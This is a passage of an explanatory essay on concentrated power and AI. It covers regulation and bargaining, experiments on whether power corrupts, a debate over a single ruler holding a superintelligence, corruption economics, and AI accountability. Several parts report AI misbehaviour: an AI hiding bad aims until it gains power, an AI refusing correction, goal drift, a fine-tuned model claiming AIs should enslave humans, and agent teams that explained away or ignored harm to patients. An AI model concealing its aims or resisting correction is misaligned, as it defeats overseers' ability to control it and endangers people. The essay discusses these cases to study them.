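*Regulation* can change the payoffs that create a trap. In the example of the two developers, a penalty of more than 31.5 for hurrying would make caution the better choice for both. A national government can impose such a penalty on firms in its territory, and a treaty can do something similar between countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer and limited trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, without a world government to force them.

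Giving up those chemicals was fairly cheap, though, because industry found substitutes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AIs may own, and taxing AI profits to support human work. They admit that such rules would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and that the more benefits a rule sacrificed, the more people would try to evade it. If only some countries adopted the rules, the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence. They therefore expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Critch also supports a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI, so that the rules can keep pace with the technology.

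*Property rights* might protect people even if nobody needed their labour, since they could live on shares in the automated economy. Rival powers would have a selfish reason to respect these rights, because a power that seized one owner's property would frighten its other trading partners. But AIs or companies might respect one another's property and still take people's, much as Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to bargain without humans. Wealth can also lose its influence when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

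*Bargaining* works best between parties who expect to meet again. Suppose the two developers play the same game repeatedly, and each threatens to hurry for ever if the other does so once. In the example, this threat can keep both careful if each round has at least a 60% chance of being followed by another. The threat fails if one win settles everything, as Herd expects with superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues hope that AI delegates could argue faithfully for people's interests and keep up with faster negotiations. The results of *Worse Together* suggest that such delegates would need good common rules as well as loyalty to their users.

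A single ruler would not need to bargain or fear a faster rival, which is the best reason to expect an escape from these traps. But the ruler would need people no more than competing companies would. cousin_it gives the example of the early United States, which had little use for the labour of Native Americans and drove them from their land. Herd answers that an economy run by superintelligence would be so productive that even 1% of its output could make everybody richer than people have ever been. cousin_it replies that rival rulers could spend any amount of wealth competing with one another, and that one who held back to help ordinary people would lose. A single ruler would not face that competition and could afford to give people the 1%, but nobody could force the ruler to do so.

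## Whether power corrupts its holder

A single ruler without rivals could be generous without endangering their rule, but whether they would be depends partly on what power does to people. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". People use this saying to make three different claims: that holding power makes people worse, that bad people want power more than others do, and that the struggle for power rewards bad conduct.

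These claims imply different remedies. If power changes people, even a well-chosen leader needs watching, and others must be able to remove him. If the problem is that bad people seek power, careful selection might be enough. If the struggle for power corrupts leaders, they might behave better once nobody could threaten their position. Elections and term limits would then have a drawback, because they keep the struggle going.

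### Giving people power at random

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people, because an official who takes bribes may have been dishonest before he took office. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports one such experiment, run with real money at a Swiss university.

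They made 162 business students leaders and another 316 followers. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. Some had three followers, who shared any loss. The students were anonymous, and followers had no say. The estimated chance that a leader profited at the followers' expense was:

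| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39% | 59% |
| **Three followers** | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with more power did more harm, but their characters may not have changed. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money, which would tempt anyone more. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20 instead of 60, so taking the points may have felt less cruel.

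A second experiment followed 168 leaders over fifteen decisions. Before anybody knew who would lead, about 81% of the students said a responsible leader would choose the default split, and only 3% said a responsible leader would take from the followers. After five decisions, Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 of the leaders two extra followers, and after ten they also gave them the more lucrative fourth option.

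Among leaders who had not endorsed taking, 81% of those with extra power took at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53% of those without it, who still had complete control over one person's pay. The estimated chance that a leader took at every opportunity rose from 20% in the first five decisions to 39% in the last five for leaders who gained power, and stayed at about 14% for the others. Most of the rise came with the fourth option, so temptation again probably explains part of it.

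Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who had scored high on honesty in an earlier questionnaire took less at first, but they found no sign that honesty protected leaders from the effect of extra power. That effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. If the same is true of rulers, choosing an honest one would help at the start but could not replace later supervision.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured 102 students' *moral identity*, meaning how important being fair, caring and generous was to their sense of themselves. Some of the students then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. More points meant a better chance in a $100 lottery,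 but the organisers would cancel the lottery if people took too many.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* reports that students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. This last group also showed more awareness of how their choices would affect others. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern in how often they admitted cheating their employers.

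The two teams may disagree because they tested different things. DeCelles's team measured the strength of students' moral identity, which is not quite the same as the honesty Bendahan's team measured with a questionnaire. DeCelles's students also only remembered having power, while Bendahan's actually had it, so Bendahan's experiment is probably the better guide for judging rulers.

### Findings that failed to replicate

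Psychologists have had trouble repeating several well-known results about power. One was that people who recall having power become worse at seeing other people's points of view. Bendahan and colleagues cite this finding to help explain why leaders took more. But a later test with nearly 3,000 participants found almost no effect, and FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists it as a failed replication.

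A study of 42 people reported that standing in a dominant pose changes people's hormones and makes them take more risks. According to the British Psychological Society, a team led by Eva Ranehill repeated the study with 200 participants. Those who adopted the poses said they felt more powerful, but their testosterone, cortisol and willingness to gamble did not change.

DeCelles's writing exercise is a form of *priming*, prompting people to think about something in the hope of changing what they do next. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of priming experiments. Only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The review covers priming in general, so it doesn't refute DeCelles, but her result needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

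The most famous demonstration that power corrupts is weak evidence. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, students assigned to play guards began to abuse the students playing prisoners. But in a recording made at the time, a member of the research team urges a reluctant guard to be tougher, so some of the guards may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Reviews of many studies suggest that power makes people bolder more reliably than it makes them immoral. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pooled 432 papers with almost 270,000 participants and found that people with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted with less restraint. Its lead author, Tyler Sabey, says in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that "power is like caffeine", because it strengthens whatever is already in a person. The research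 links power both to helping others and to aggression, rash decisions and sexual harassment.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results on whether feeling powerful for a short time makes people more or less helpful. Overall, it made no significant difference. But powerful people were considerably more helpful than powerless ones when others could see what they did, and somewhat less helpful when nobody could, though the second difference could be due to chance. Only 23 of the results came from studies that made clear whether others could see, so the effect of being observed is far from settled. The pattern fits the Swiss experiments, where leaders acted anonymously, and suggests that a ruler who can work in secret is more dangerous than one with the same power in public view.

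### Who seeks power

If power mostly strengthens existing traits, it matters a great deal who gets it. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times and report the numbers, and paid them more for reporting higher ones. Nobody could prove that a particular roll was false, but a student who reported far too many sixes had almost certainly lied. Students with above-average totals were about six percentage points more likely to want a government job. Government nurses who seemed to cheat more in the same game were also more likely to miss work without a valid reason, so the game probably measures a kind of dishonesty that matters in office.

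In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries. The more honest students preferred public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries there would attract more dishonest candidates.

The two studies suggest that dishonest people go wherever they expect to gain most. If so, a country's good record would give little protection when the post is control of a superintelligence, because nothing else would offer as much money, status or freedom from punishment. This extrapolates a long way from students choosing ordinary careers, though.

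*Avoiding the Perils of Power* (Dorf on Law, 2016) summarises the work of the psychologist Dacher Keltner, who found that decent people are more likely than bullies to gain power in many settings, because others prefer to give it to someone who will use it for the common good. Keltner also found that such people become more selfish once they have power. His finding about who gains power applies where power depends on other people's support, which someone who could seize control with AI might not need.

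Even a modest bias in selection can matter. In replies to readers, Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most other beings, but he thinks such people are overrepresented among the powerful. Suppose the figure is 1%. If sadists are twice as likely as others to reach the top, a ruler has about a 2% chance of being one. If they are ten times as likely, the chance is about 9%. With five rulers selected independently under that tenfold bias, the chance that at least one is a sadist rises to about 38%, so five rulers are worse than one if a single sadist is enough to ruin the world.

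### How much one person's character matters

A bad leader does less harm if other people can block his decisions. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares economic growth before and after a leader's death to measure how much individual leaders affect it. Jones and Olken used only deaths in office from illness or accident, and found 57 since the Second World War. Voters and plotters often remove a leader because the economy is doing badly, but a heart attack or a plane crash can happen whatever the state of the economy. If growth changes sharply after such deaths more often than at other times, the change of leader is the likely reason.

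Jones and Olken's "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005) found large changes in economic growth after the deaths of autocrats, especially those who ruled without political parties or a legislature, and no detectable effect in democracies. China's economy, for example, grew by less than 2% a year under Mao Zedong and by nearly 6% a year after he died in 1976.

The study shows that a country's fortunes depend more on one person when nobody can restrain that person, and the same would presumably be true of an entire world under one unchecked ruler. The study doesn't show that autocrats are worse on average, because growth sometimes fell after one died. Unlike the other remedies, restraints limit the damage whether the ruler was bad from the start, changed in office or learned bad habits on the way up.

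However, Jones and Olken measured economic growth, and a ruler can be cruel while the economy does well. A whole circle of officials may also lose power when a leader dies in office, so the effect may not be due to the leader's character alone.

### Herd's case for secure power

Seth Herd accepts that powerful people have often behaved terribly but thinks the saying "power corrupts" is wrong about the cause. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that past rulers did most of their harm because they were insecure, needed other people's labour or were badly informed. He thinks a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have none of these problems.

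He writes that most monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power, so they had a strong reason to crush anyone who might threaten them. Economic need also made rulers cruel. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo to get rubber, and some of the worst treatment of Russian serfs seems to have come from nobles who faced financial ruin. A ruler whose machines did all the work would not have this economic motive.

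Bad information did enormous damage too. The party chief of the Soviet Union's Ryazan region promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He met the target by slaughtering so many animals that later output collapsed, and then killed himself. Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which ate grain, left insects to destroy the crops. Herd estimates that famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted. An honest superintelligence would have no reason to fear the ruler and could tell him that his plan would fail.

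On this view, a ruler needs only slightly more goodwill than ill will, because generosity would require so little sacrifice. Herd thinks most people meet that standard, including most people now in power, though he considers the powerful somewhat worse than average.

He also makes the bolder claim that secure power "purifies": a ruler who is safe and has centuries to reflect will gradually make his beliefs and values more consistent. The ruler would still hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask the AI whether they had a point. Since nobody could hurt him, he could admit that they did. A mostly kind ruler should therefore become kinder, but one whose values were cruel overall would become more consistently cruel. That possibility is the main source of Herd's estimated 1% to 10% risk of a truly horrible outcome.

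The Swiss experiments test part of this on a small scale. The leaders were secure, since nobody could punish or replace them, and they knew exactly what each choice would cost their followers. Most of them still took the money at least once. But they had something to gain, whereas Herd's ruler would already have more than he could use. If Herd is right, the ruler's generosity must come mainly from abundance, since security and good information were not enough to make the students generous.

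### Replies to Herd

In their debate, cousin_it answers that Leopold treated Belgians well while he was brutalising the Congolese. Leopold was equally secure and had the same character in both cases, so cousin_it attributes the difference to his having much more power over the Congolese. Herd can reply that Leopold wanted rubber from the Congo and could not exploit Belgians in the same way. Both explanations fit, because the people a ruler can most easily exploit are usually those with the least power to resist.

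cousin_it also doubts that a ruler who could spare resources for others would spend them on the existing population. He might create new people he liked better, or keep the ones who pleased him and discard the rest. Even a ruler who wanted to do good might impose a religion or an ideology on everyone. Abundance makes it cheaper to help people, but it makes it cheaper to remake them too.

The ruler might not want an honest adviser either. cousin_it thinks rulers have always preferred yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI, and sees the US government's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions as a sign of this. A flattering AI could lead a ruler to think of other people as less important or less real. Herd answers that a superintelligence would not flatter by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But he admits that people tend to avoid those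 who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this could lead a ruler to ask for it.

One reader argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral progress because something has gone wrong in their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it. A ruler with every pleasure on demand might never reach that point. The reader asked Herd to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he asks for one. Such a child seems unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and it is unclear why an adult in the same position would.

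Herd replied that the ruler doesn't need to change, because the average person's present values, applied with great power and intelligence, would be good for people. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the ruler's existing goodwill and gives up the more surprising claim that power would improve him.

The same reader objected to the idea that a ruler who lives long enough will eventually choose to improve, since he might do something irreversible first. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that he opens himself to honest criticism for good, and a 1% chance that he shuts it out for good, perhaps by having the AI remove his doubts. However long he lives, the chance that he ends up open to criticism cannot exceed 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. If the two choices are equally likely, the limit is 50%.

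Another reader pointed out that people can still want adulation once they are safe. Many people today are physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture and opinion to keep everyone's admiration. Herd called this a good point, but he thinks the easiest way to win approval would be to give people what they want, and that admiration loses much of its appeal when it is compulsory. However, many dictators have filled their countries with statues of themselves and forced crowds to cheer, so compulsory admiration evidently appeals to some people.

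Herd's list of risks includes the possibility that *the struggle for power selects bad people and makes them worse*. A reader suggested that good people might refuse to take over the world even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to persuade them that somebody worse will do it if they don't. But a manipulative AI would say the same thing, and Claude's constitution treats being persuaded by such an argument as a warning sign.

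One hostile commenter summarised Herd's view as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that most people have selfish desires, and that evil people are those willing to hurt others to satisfy them. On this view, rulers who tortured people for profit were bad even if they took no pleasure in it. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that most people have more empathy than sadism. The disagreement is partly about indifference. A ruler who cares a little about strangers would help them when it required no sacrifice, but one who doesn't care at all would have no reason to, and might hurt them for amusement or to make a political point.

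Nobody can settle this debate with existing evidence, because no one has ever held absolute power. The experiments lasted minutes or hours and involved small sums, and researchers could stop them at any time. Historical rulers all aged, depended on other people and could lose their positions. Herd is right that their record doesn't directly apply, but this removes much of the evidence for his optimism as well as for his critics' fears.

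Rulers who became more secure offer a partial test. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, yet in 1937 and 1938 his police shot hundreds of thousands of people. Herd could answer that Stalin still feared plots and a war with Germany. If so, some people may never feel safe, however little threatens them. The struggle for power might also favour suspicious people, since those who trust their rivals are easier to overthrow.

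### Whether an AI could be corrupted

Much of the evidence about humans would not apply to an AI that held power. Yudkowsky once expected a designed mind to escape corruption because it would lack humans' evolutionary history. Power seems to affect people largely through emotion, and perhaps through hormones such as testosterone. Today's models have no hormones, and giving one power does not by itself change the parameters that developers set in training.

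An AI could nonetheless behave worse after it gained power. It might have had bad aims all along and hidden them until then, which would look like corruption from the outside. Once in power, it might also imitate the many rulers in its training data who became corrupt.

*Goal drift*, in which an AI's aims change over time, is a different problem. It can result from further training, changes the AI makes to itself, or mistakes in passing its aims to a successor. Small changes in training can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

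Even a chatbot with no authority can drift, but an AI that controlled its own training could also refuse correction.

Power could still cause drift if the AI kept learning from people's reactions. Subjects afraid of the AI would praise its decisions, whether good or bad, and it would learn to make more like them. The AI would be in a similar position to a dictator whose officials are afraid to bring him bad news, although it need not feel pride or enjoy the praise.

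People could test an AI for corruption in ways they can't test a human ruler. They could put thousands of copies in simulated positions of power and see how each behaved, as long as the copies didn't realise the power wasn't real. They could also keep an unchanged copy and regularly compare its decisions with the ruling AI's. The comparison would reveal drift but not a flaw that both versions shared, and it would help only if somebody outside the AI's control could still restore the old version.

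## Whether dividing power makes anyone answerable

An election, a court or a saved copy of an AI can correct a ruler only if somebody uses it. Dividing power increases the number of people who could use it. Brin's idea of reciprocal accountability assumes that they will, because rivals gain by exposing one another. But people who share power may prefer to collude and split the gains, or each may assume that somebody else is keeping watch.

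### When every official can charge a toll

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argue that the amount of bribery in a country depends heavily on how its government is organised, and is especially high where the government is too weak to control its own agencies. They treat a corrupt official rather like a shopkeeper selling permits, so the amount of bribery depends partly on whether other officials sell the same permit or a different one.

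Suppose a hundred people want to open businesses, and 100 − *P* of them will still do so if the bribes total *P* dollars per business. If one official controls the only permit, he makes the most by charging $50. Fifty businesses open, and he collects $2,500.

If several officials can issue the same permit, an applicant who thinks one official's bribe is too high can go to another. The officials undercut each other until the bribe is close to zero.

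Now suppose every business needs two permits, and a different official controls each. If one charges about $33, the other does best by charging the same. The applicant pays $67, more than a single corrupt official would have charged, and only 33 businesses open. When setting his bribe, each official ignores the customers it drives away from the other. Both would earn more if they agreed to charge $25 each, but either could then gain by secretly raising his price.

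| Who issues the permits | Total bribes per business | Businesses that open | Officials' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several officials, any of whom can issue the one permit | About $0 | About 100 | About $0 |
| One official | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Two officials, each with a separate permit | $67 | 33 | $2,222 |
| Five officials, each with a separate permit | $83 | 17 | $1,389 |

If an applicant needs *n* separate permits, the bribes total 100*n*/(*n* + 1), so each added official raises the amount the applicant pays. Dividing an office between two people can therefore end bribery or increase it, depending on whether the public can use either official or must deal with both.

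The veto holders discussed earlier are in the same position as officials who each control a separate permit. If five governments must all agree before anyone takes some drastic step, each can demand something in return for its consent. A good proposal can fail because together they demand too much, even if nobody has misjudged it.

The example assumes that the permit is for something useful. If any one of five regulators could license a dangerous laboratory, the laboratory would apply to the most lenient. Competition between officials could therefore drive safety requirements towards zero, as well as bribes.

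### Bribes on the road to Medan

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the theory on two long-distance roads in Indonesia. Both ran from the province of Aceh, where a thirty-year civil war had just ended, to the city of Medan in neighbouring North Sumatra. Police and soldiers had set up checkpoints along both roads, and a driver had to pass every checkpoint on his route to deliver his cargo.

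Surveyors rode with the drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. The officers apparently didn't notice the surveyors, because most drivers travelled with an assistant anyway. A bribe at a checkpoint was usually about a dollar, or a packet or two of cigarettes, but all the illegal payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost. The officers seldom pretended to be enforcing a rule, and mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of the 5,387 payments at checkpoints.

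Under the peace agreement, the government withdrew more than 30,000 police and soldiers from Aceh. On the road from Meulaboh, the average number of checkpoints inside the province fell from about 31 to between two and three. North Sumatra kept its forces and its dozen or so checkpoints on that road. Olken and Barron found that the officers there demanded larger bribes once drivers had fewer to pay in Aceh.

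When the number of checkpoints on the whole route fell by 1%, the average bribe at a checkpoint in North Sumatra rose by roughly 0.5% to 0.8%. Olken and Barron estimate that cutting the checkpoints on the two roads by 80%, from 90 to 18, reduced the total paid at them by only 51%.

This result shows that officers adjusted their bribes to what others were charging, but not whether they acted separately. A single boss who set every bribe would have raised the average by 1% for each 1% fall in checkpoints, and most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule that out. A comparison of individual districts gives better evidence. If each district's commander had set the bribes, the cost of crossing the district should have stayed the same when checkpoints closed. It fell by about 0.6% for each 1% fall in checkpoints, which suggests that officers set their own bribes.

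The last officer to give permission may also have the most bargaining power, because a driver who has nearly arrived has more to lose by turning back. On the Meulaboh road, bribes rose by about 16% from the beginning of a trip to the end, as the theory predicts. The other road showed no clear pattern, perhaps because many trucks stopped at towns along the way.

The weigh stations on these roads existed to enforce a safety rule. By law, a truck more than 5% over the weight limit had to unload the excess, and its driver had to go to court. But 84% of trucks were over that margin, and 42% were more than 50% over the limit. Only 3% of the overweight trucks received a ticket. The drivers of the rest paid a bribe, as did two-thirds of drivers whose trucks were within the limit.

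Heavier trucks paid more, about 36 cents for each extra ton. But the damage a truck does to a road rises with roughly the fourth power of its weight, so a truck 50% over the limit does about five times as much damage as one at the limit. The inspectors had turned a rule that protected the road into a source of income, and having two weigh stations on each road did not prevent this.

None of the officers had much reason to expose the others. Exposure came instead from outsiders who took no share of the bribes. In April 2006, Olken and Barron released early results at a press conference, and Aceh's main newspaper made them its lead story for four days. About two weeks later, the police raided an illegal checkpoint, and the number of checkpoints in the province dropped by more than a quarter. The size of the drop depends on the statistical method, so publicity may not explain all of it.

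### More tiers of government

*Political decentralization and corruption* (Fan, Lin and Treisman, 2009) used a survey that asked firms in 80 countries about their experience of bribery. Firms reported more frequent bribery in countries with more tiers of government or administration. They also reported more where there were more local public employees for a given amount of local revenue, and less where local or central governments took in a larger share of national income. Underfunded officials may be more tempted to take bribes.

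*Decentralization and Corruption*, which compares 158 countries, seems to contradict this, as it found less corruption where local governments had more power. Both findings can be true. Adding a tier of government gives a firm one more office to satisfy, while moving power to a town council may let voters deal with an authority they know and can replace. Neither study can prove this explanation, because countries differ in many ways that affect both their constitutions and how corrupt they are.

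### Mayors who wanted another term

Brazil offers a clearer test of what elections can do. Mayors there may serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term have to think about the voters. In 2003, the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the auditors' reports to compare mayors and found that those who could stand again misappropriated 27% less than those who couldn't.

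Second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, so the comparison isn't as clean as an experiment. The audit lottery came closer to one, because chance determined whether auditors reached a town before or after an election. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, their earlier 2006 paper, Ferraz and Finan found that audits before the election reduced the mayor's chance of reelection by about 20%. The effect was larger in towns with a radio station. Auditors could see what the mayor had done, radio stations broadcast their findings, and voters could then remove him.

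A Brazilian mayor had far more power over his town than any single officer had over the road to Medan, yet the mayor was easier to hold to account because voters knew whom to blame for missing money. A truck driver who paid thirty small bribes had no single official to blame for the total, and no power to dismiss one.

Even so, the prospect of an election did not prevent most of the theft. It also works only if the mayor cannot cancel the vote, and people would lose that protection under a ruler with an obedient army of machines.

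### When each guard relies on the others

People who share a duty may fail to carry it out even if none of them is corrupt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman explains Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

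One problem is *common errors*, the shared failures that engineers try to prevent by keeping backup systems apart. Norman gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems for its controls. In one accident, damage to a single part of the aircraft cut all three. Enlarging a guard force carries a similar risk, because each new recruit might be working for the terrorists and could betray all the other guards.

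Another problem is *shirking*, where people check less carefully because they know that others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, even though more than a hundred people had helped review it. Norman guesses that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané measured this effect in a 1968 experiment in which students overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. If five real listeners had each acted independently with a 31% chance of going for help, the victim would have had an 84% chance of getting help from at least one, about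 the same as the 85% chance with a single listener.

Sagan's remaining reason is *overcompensation*, taking more risks because a backup exists. A driver with a seat belt may drive faster. Suppose an outside tester catches nine out of ten dangerous flaws in an AI company's models. If the company relies on the tester and lets through ten times as many flaws, the public is no better off than it was without the tester.

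How much these effects matter depends on their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers behind Sagan's illustration of shirking. In it, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's individual chance. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would reduce everybody's chance by 15% of its current value. The two assumptions give very different results:

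| Guards | No shirking | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | Almost 100% | 0% | 91% |

Adding a third guard makes security worse under Sagan's assumption. Under Bunn's, extra guards help until there are about five, and several more do little harm. Both assumptions predict much worse security than the calculation that ignores shirking. Bunn points out that no public data show which assumption is closer to the truth, and that the answer may differ between sites and cultures.

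He also gives reasons why larger groups can be better. Some guards at American power plants said that they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but might fight if there were more of them. One traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards but may make little difference in a force of twenty. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, as the armed forces do with nuclear weapons. This rule gives each person the duty of watching one other, so neither can leave it to the group.

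States also shirk. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were together much stronger than Germany, but each hoped the others would bear most of the burden of stopping it. The calculations in which any one decent power can hold back a tyrant depend on at least one of them trying.

### Why teams of AI agents were less careful than one

Developers increasingly divide work among teams of AI agents, so it matters whether the agents shirk too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran the same Claude model. The agents in each team shared a goal, so any failure to correct a mistake did not come from rivalry or bad aims.

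In one task, the agents had to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the hundred patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would pay for treating only 14, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget.

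A single agent wrote the whole program. In a team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

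To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the agents' records. It noted whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did these things less often. Each coder could finish its own part without seeing what the whole program did to patients, and coders who did see the harm sometimes left it to somebody else or explained it away.

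Averaged over all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to about 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the original gap. The behaviours may not have caused all of that 84%, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them at random.

Several obvious remedies failed. Having the coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. What helped most was choosing one coder as *safety lead*, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any part of it, and also having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The table gives the change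 in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 |

The agents could discuss problems in a group chat, but this didn't settle who had to solve them. The lead had to look at the whole program and could rewrite another agent's work without asking. On their own, the written requirements seem to have made each coder more cautious about its own part without making the agents test more.

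The results were less consistent in the second task, where the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, after having the largest on the sepsis task. The others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Having a lead didn't help consistently on its own, and combining a lead with written requirements was again the most reliable remedy. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the overall gap, a figure that could be due to chance. Shared responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well, but it probably doesn't explain every failure by a team.

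In a third set of tasks, teams wrote proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams with an added ethics lead from outside the chain of command wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

These scores also reward caution. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases, but at four times the permitted cost. A lead who can rewrite everything is also a small single point of failure, because a lead with bad aims could do more damage than any of the other seven coders. A leader often helped agents coordinate in *Worse Together* too, but the leaders in both experiments meant well.

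### Who can hold AI developers to account

The cases above suggest that accountability requires a particular person or body with both the ability to correct the whole result and a reason to do it. Having people who can see, judge and penalize a holder of power is not enough. Brazilian voters had both once the auditors and the radio had informed them, and the safety lead had both by appointment. The officers on the Aceh road could each see part of the extortion, but all of them gained from it. The ordinary coders were willing to help but had no duty beyond their own part of the program.

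Several governments are now trying to create such a body for the companies that build the most capable AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors with enough access could examine unreleased models, which the public can't.

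The arrangement has weaknesses. It carries out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, so the accord itself gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores its auditor. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might use them. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

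An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this last problem is serious but solvable. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors, who no longer depended on the companies they were judging, were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

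State laws have more force than the accord but mostly rely on what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, in effect since January, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, although the developer writes the framework itself. The law also covers some risks from models used only internally within a company, and it protects employees who reveal serious dangers. That protection may be its most valuable part, because employees can often see things that a regulator wouldn't know to ask about.

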